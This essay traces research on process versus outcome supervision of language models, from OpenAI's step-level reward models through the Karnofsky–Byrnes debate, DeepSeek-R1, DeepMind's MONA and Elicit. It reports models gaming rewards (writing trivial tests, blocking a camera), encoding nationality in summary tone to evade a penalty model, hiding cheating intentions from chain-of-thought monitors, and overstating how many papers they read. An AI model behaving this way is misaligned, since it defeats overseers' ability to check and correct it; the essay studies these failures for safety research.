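OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) did the most to make "process supervision" mean feedback on each step. It used GPT-4 and MATH, a much harder set of problems than GSM8K. The model wrote each solution one step to a line, and people labelled every step up to the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

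A reward model then learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of its *n* steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores about 0.82. If one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.17, so one bad step is enough to give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. Longer solutions score slightly lower even when every step is sound.

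The researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and took the one that each reward model scored highest. The solution picked using the step-trained model was correct 78.2 per cent of the time. The outcome-trained model, which was trained on final answers, did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step-trained model as the number of solutions grew. On recent science exams and mathematics competitions, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the step-trained model scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 per cent for the most common answer.

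The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods, with the large step-trained model providing the labels instead of people. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues explained that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed is less informative than learning where it went wrong. They thought DeepMind had found little difference in final answers because it had so few step labels.

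They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance developers lose, or the extra expense they take on, to make a system safer, and here the method they considered safer also worked better. This was good news for anyone who shared Ought's fear that end-to-end training would perform better, though the researchers said they did not know how far the result would hold beyond mathematics.

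The experiment was also narrower than that conclusion, because OpenAI used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the model that wrote them on its scores. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI's announcement of the result, also said that the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this claim, though it may well be true.

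This work also did not test decomposition, because one model wrote each solution from beginning to end and no step went to a separate component with a limited job. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written steps do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning unless the system is strictly modular. OpenAI's step labellers could see the correct final answer, and DeepMind's had a full reference solution, so people in both experiments used known results to help them judge the process.

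### Approval instead of consequences

Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had funded Ought. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, published in August 2022, he described what an imaginary AI company might do to reduce the risk of a takeover. One option was to reward an AI based only on whether its plans made sense to people, not on how well they later worked.

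Karnofsky filled in the details in a long online discussion with Steven Byrnes (*All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*). In the process he described, the AI thinks about what to do next for up to some maximum time, does it, and starts again. Usually nobody intervenes. Occasionally an overseer stops the AI before it acts, has it generate several alternative actions, examines them closely and adjusts the AI towards the best one.

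Let *hₜ* be everything that has happened so far and *aₜ* the action the AI proposes. Training raises the overseer's approval, A(*hₜ*, *aₜ*), and changes only the thinking that led to *aₜ*. The formula includes nothing that happens after *aₜ*, so any money or influence an action would quietly bring the AI can't raise its score unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

Byrnes's example of a task was to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The three meanings of process supervision would lead developers to build quite different systems for it:

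| Meaning | What happens in the lidar project | What people may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition, as in Ought's essay | Separate components find patents, list parts and compare costs, and people check each one's work | The inside of each small component |
| Step-level feedback, as in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments | One model writes out its reasoning, and people or a reward model score each line | Any computation the written lines leave out |
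| Approval-based feedback, as Karnofsky proposed | The AI proposes an action, such as emailing a supplier, and an overseer rates it before anyone learns the result | Hours of thinking before each proposal |

Byrnes published his critique, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, in July 2023. At first he had found the idea almost a "shell game", because nobody can see the computation that produces each step an AI prints. An AI could print that its next step is to search every patent on lidar, then work out how to escape before printing the next line. The plan on the screen would look the same, and we would naturally assume that the AI was only searching patents. This objection also applies to step-level feedback.

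Karnofsky replied that his version did not depend on seeing inside the AI. Its benefit was "pretty much just that you aren't differentially reinforcing dangerous behavior". Byrnes suspected that the real protection came from confining the AI, and offered a counterexample in which the AI has internet access while it thinks, breaks into a website to read a textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose a better first step. The overseer approves the step and so rewards the break-in. Karnofsky answered that the AI could work freely most of the time, as long as it had no internet access while generating the alternatives for an audit. Byrnes then restated the idea, and Karnofsky agreed.

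Byrnes came to accept that the method solves a real problem. In ordinary training, an AI might gain a little influence by accident, do better at its task as a result, and be rewarded. Over many rounds, it could learn to seek power more skilfully without anyone noticing the early cases. Approval-based feedback prevents this because the reward doesn't depend on what the influence achieves. The AI would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes thought this was much less dangerous.

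Byrnes was more worried about the goals an AI might form even under process-based supervision. An overseer approves actions that seem likely to turn out well, so an AI that predicts consequences will also be better at predicting approval. It may come to care about the consequences themselves. As long as the consequences it wants also win approval, training strengthens that motivation, and the problem might appear only when a very capable AI finds a way to get what it wants without approval. In the post, Byrnes quoted a response from Karnofsky, who accepted that this could happen but thought it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding an AI for unintended results. Byrnes later retitled the post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, adding the name under which researchers went on to test the idea.

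Much of their disagreement was about how people would build advanced AI. Karnofsky hoped it would learn mostly by imitating human text, while Byrnes expected it to rely much more on reinforcement learning. Karnofsky maintained that his argument would hold even for an AI trained only by reinforcement learning, if every reward came from approval.

Byrnes's stronger complaint was about the alignment tax, which he thought might be so high that the AI could do nothing important. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but the overseer hasn't spent months on the design and can't easily tell. Because the AI is optimizing only for her approval, not for a good airplane, she has to pick this question out of a thousand or a million similarly reasonable proposals as the one that moves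 the project forward. To judge that well, she might have to redo much of the project herself.

The same difficulty arises when an AI proposes to gather information. If it proposes to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules, the overseer can judge whether she would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. And an AI that acts only on reasons its overseer can follow will never make a move like the one that at first baffled experts when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a champion.

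This seems to conflict with OpenAI's negative alignment tax, but Lightman and colleagues scored steps in mathematics, where a person can check a line in a minute or two. Byrnes was writing about much more capable AI working on long projects, and he accepted that the tax might be zero or negative for the models of 2023. He also warned that his view assumed AI that learns more like a human brain than a language model does, and that there might be good replies he hadn't found.

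Byrnes directed all of this at Karnofsky's version. He set aside Ought's version, which he thought depended instead on limiting the hidden computation in each step. But he also wrote that if each step allows only a little hidden thinking, he stops worrying that the AI will suddenly turn on people and starts to doubt that it can do much useful work. That doubt applies to Ought's version. Ought had shown that small steps could find a placebo in a paper, but designing an airplane is much harder.

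## Outcome-trained reasoning models and the authors' later view, 2024 to 2026

Byrnes had expected developers to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and from 2024 they did. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, that September. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on tasks whose final answers a program can check. Outcome-based training has worked very well on these tasks, as Stuhlmüller and Byun would have predicted. It is less clear how it affects the reasoning that leads to the answer, or how well it can work on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

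### Rewarding only the final answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried each question 16 times. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the model's code against a set of tests. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of the group:

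advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This example ignores the reward the model also earned for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Training reinforces everything in a right attempt, including any bad step that didn't make the answer wrong.

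On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek gave this version no human examples of reasoning because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. This was nearly the opposite of what Ought had wanted, which was for models to follow steps that people understand. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company made the reasoning more readable by adding a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance and so imposed a small alignment tax.

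Guo and colleagues had also tried step-level reward models, and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps.
- It is hard to tell whether a step in the middle is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people can't label enough of them.
- A model trained against a learned judge finds ways to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the judge.

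The point about exploitation also applies to learned judges of final answers, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks too. It is a reason to prefer programs to learned judges, whether they judge steps or final answers. The other two points are a bigger problem for Ought, whose approach needs steps that people can identify and assess. But Guo and colleagues still thought step-level reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers, the only thing OpenAI had used one for in 2023.

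DeepSeek's method also reached its limits where Ought had said outcome-based training would. DeepSeek had no reliable way to check results on tasks such as writing, so it used human-annotated examples instead. It trained against learned preferences for only the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training led the model to game them. Guo and colleagues called reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

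### How much the steps add

OpenAI had argued in 2023 that step labels help because a failed attempt doesn't show where it went wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) examines how large this advantage has to be in theory. Suppose an attempt has *H* steps and each step earns a reward. Under process supervision (here meaning step-level feedback) the learner sees every reward, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total:

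R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

A learner can recover the value of individual steps from totals if its data covers the situations and actions that matter, much as a shopper can work out item prices from the totals on many different receipts. Under this condition, the analysis finds no inherent statistical gap between outcome and process supervision, though the proof also assumes that the learner can represent the correct solution. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, when the learner works from a fixed set of data, seeing only totals worsens the bound by one extra factor of *H*, the number of steps.

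This depends on the outcome being a sum. The 2026 analysis also proves that when the outcome records only whether every step succeeded, learning can become exponentially harder, even with good coverage. If twenty independent steps each succeed half the time, all twenty succeed about once in a million attempts, and every other attempt is recorded as the same failure, no matter how many steps succeeded. Many proofs and programs are closer to this case, since one mistake can ruin them.

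Both analyses are about how much data a learner needs when the outcome is what people want. Ought feared that the outcome would be a poor measure of what people want, and more data doesn't fix that.

A model can also get better answers while its reasoning gets worse. DeepMind's raters had seen signs of this in 2022 on children's arithmetic problems, and *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found a much stronger effect in chess. Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy to about 54 per cent but badly damaged the written analysis. In nearly 70 per cent of cases, one small model's choice contradicted its own estimates of the chances of winning. The number of different moves another model considered per position fell from 2.20 to 1.65, apparently because it repeated the same moves instead of comparing alternatives. In a separate chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training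 Data* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning discussed moving its king to f2 and making better use of its rooks, then moved a pawn from b2 to b3, which it hadn't mentioned.

The first chess study's team then added a reward for the reasoning. A program extracted specific claims from the model's analysis and checked whether each was true. Accuracy was as high as with outcome-only training, and the reasoning was substantially better. This is step-level feedback without a learned judge, so it avoids much of the trouble DeepSeek had. But it depends on a program that can check claims about a chess position, and nobody has such a program for drug safety or AI policy.

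### MONA

Good feedback on every step may not make a system safe. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, even when those steps have their own rewards. A model can therefore learn steps that look good to a judge and also set up an undeserved high score later.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it turns approval-based feedback into a training rule. In a situation *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* with the highest value of

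r(s, a) + expected later rewards

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. In practice the researchers cut each task into single steps and trained on each one separately. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

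Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, tested this on invented loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised an application. It then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the applicant. It earned 1 point for matching the "correct" decision and lost 1 point otherwise. The researchers had rigged the data so that whether income exceeded expenses predicted this decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicted it every time: Welsh applicants should be accepted and English ones rejected. A second model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Without using nationality, the best average score was

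0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the penalty. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Its decisions got much worse when they swapped the nationalities across the test applications. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities did not affect its performance.

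The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, and the model still used tone even though it earned points for mentioning nationality.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Ought's warning about joint training. The work had two separate steps, and the second got all its information through readable text. Yet when the final score trained both steps, the summary began to do more than summarize. The same thing happened when the researchers used MONA but based the approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model that read the summaries, so approval protects against this only if it doesn't depend on results.

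In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, when asked to sort a list, the model would write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submit code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on the models' own tests and higher on tests the researchers had held back.

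In both experiments, MONA gave up reward that the researchers didn't want the model to earn, but it will sometimes give up reward they do want. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", because a model can't learn an excellent strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. With a good enough overseer, a model trained with MONA can still do better than one that imitates an expert. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected outputs, so the steps have to be small enough for someone to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating.

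In a 2025 online discussion, Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on MONA, said he didn't object to outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers. He cared much more about how models were trained on long, fuzzy tasks. He saw signs that developers would use outcomes there too, but thought the question was still open. Another participant expected process-based training to be uncompetitive and thought mixing it with outcome-based training would be bad. DeepSeek's results support the prediction about competitiveness for mathematics and programming. There is much less evidence about long, fuzzy tasks, and two-step experiments like MONA's can't provide it.

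### Cheating, and hiding it

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 that AI systems would learn to game people's measures, and the systems in these experiments did. DeepSeek's model exploited learned preferences when trained against them for too long, and DeepMind's wrote tests it could hardly fail. Farquhar and colleagues produced a small case of the sensor tampering that the 2022 essay had warned about. On a four-by-four grid, a simple agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended once a camera detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while with MONA it pushed in only one, as the researchers intended.

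These cases support the prediction, but the DeepMind researchers designed their tasks to make cheating possible, and a toy grid is much simpler than a real institution. DeepSeek also limited its problem by stopping training early, without adopting anything like Ought's design.

One possible remedy is to penalise the model when its chain of thought shows that it plans to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tested this. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put such pressure on the chain of thought. According to Shah, many people at OpenAI had also opposed process-based training because they wanted to keep training pressure off the chain of thought so that it would remain informative.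 Ought's essay hadn't anticipated that some researchers would prefer outcome-based training for safety reasons.

OpenAI's experiment is good evidence against grading a chain of thought, at least when the grade punishes admissions. The model that writes the reasoning also takes the action, so it can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. In Ought's design, by contrast, the text each component writes is its contribution to the work. If the component that reads a paper's methods section omits the placebo, the next component doesn't have that information. OpenAI didn't test a system like that. The loan experiment came closer, and in it readable text carried a hidden message once the step that wrote the text was trained on the final result. Ought wanted to train each component on its own task, which removes the incentive to hide messages as long as nobody is later tempted into training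 the components together.

### Elicit after 2023

Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in September 2023, and raised $9 million from investors. By April 2024, it was earning revenue at a rate of over $1 million a year. That month, Stuhlmüller and Byun gave an interview for Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research* and described their method much as they had in 2022. Byun thought explicit steps would matter even more if AI surpassed human understanding, because people would still need a way to audit its work.

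Ought had originally broken tasks down partly because models could read only a little at a time, so a paper had to be cut into pieces. Byun said Elicit's focus was shifting from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation, now that models could read much more.

In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller joked that he and Byun had been "young and naive" when they decided that a system should be right for the right reasons. He thought the argument had mostly held up. His team had recently asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many papers each had read. He said the models tend to call this a fair question and admit that they didn't read all 100. He blamed training that rewards reports for looking right to someone who doesn't check them. The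 example illustrates the problem with judging a literature review by its appearance, but he called it an anecdote and gave no figures for the separate products, one of which he sells.

Elicit's answer is a small programming language in which an AI agent writes its research plan, for example to screen every paper and then extract the same data from each one that passes. Ordinary software runs the program, so the agent can't skip papers and say it read them. Byun said this ensures that paper 9,999 goes through the same process as paper 5. She claimed that no other model could guarantee this, although Stuhlmüller thought Anthropic had recently launched something similar. The guarantee is only that the steps happen, so a model can still misread a paper.

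In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to replace outcome-based training as far as possible. Elicit now runs on large AI companies' general models, which Stuhlmüller describes as trained on outcomes, and imposes a process on them from outside. It still trains some models itself, mostly to make the work cheaper at scale. Byun said they were always trying to keep the system transparent without giving up the power of the models, because an overly rigid design runs up against the "bitter lesson" that general methods that scale with computation tend to outperform hand-designed ones.

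Stuhlmüller and Byun have also changed their minds about how people should check the work. Ought built ICE so that developers could open any step and see what had happened. Byun said one lesson from ICE was that following every step in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. She would rather test whether the conclusions are consistent with each other and how much they change when the inputs change. For instance, a pharmaceutical company could leave out the weakest trials and see whether its preferred drug still came out ahead, without rereading thousands of extractions.

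Stuhlmüller added that even if nobody supervises the process, the output could include a "certificate" that lets people check the reasoning. This can be a formal proof in mathematics, while in less exact fields it might include citations, a list of what the system examined, and an account of how the conclusion would change if the evidence changed. He thought such certificates were badly underdeveloped outside mathematics, partly because they would be too much work for people to write.

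Some answers don't come with a short proof that people can check. A system that finds a paper refuting a claim can show the paper, but a system that reports no such paper exists has to show that it searched in a way that would have found one. The evidence is then the record of the search, so people have to check the process. Stuhlmüller thinks they can learn a lot from a model's tool calls, the requests it makes to search or open files, even when the company hides the model's chain of thought. For example, tool calls can show that a model assessed a study's conclusions without opening the methods section.

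He was more cautious about using such checks for training. Someone auditing a finished model can learn from a few imperfect checks, but a model in training will optimize hard against them and exploit their gaps. This fits what happened at DeepSeek and OpenAI. The same problem limits what he now expects from decomposition. He thought it was fairly tractable to check many important properties of a plan, such as whether its claims are consistent, but much harder to break something like a company's strategy entirely into formally verifiable parts.

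Stuhlmüller found AI models "surprisingly useless" for strategic planning, even with access to his email and company data. He thought this was because developers can most easily train models on tasks that are easy to verify. This is one user's impression, but it matches the imbalance he and Byun warned about in 2022.

Stuhlmüller and Byun have a commercial interest in process supervision. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, seven of the top 20 life sciences companies use Elicit, some of them to decide which drug targets to pursue or to defend prices to regulators. These customers pay for a process they can show to others, so the revenue is evidence that people want checkable work, but it is weak evidence about whether the most powerful AI systems will be built that way. Stuhlmüller thought it was still open whether the solution would look more like checking outputs or checking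 processes, and that AI could make society's reasoning better or worse. He suggested that good reasoning might have its own "basin of attraction", since people who get better at seeing the truth may also see why they should invest in improving further.
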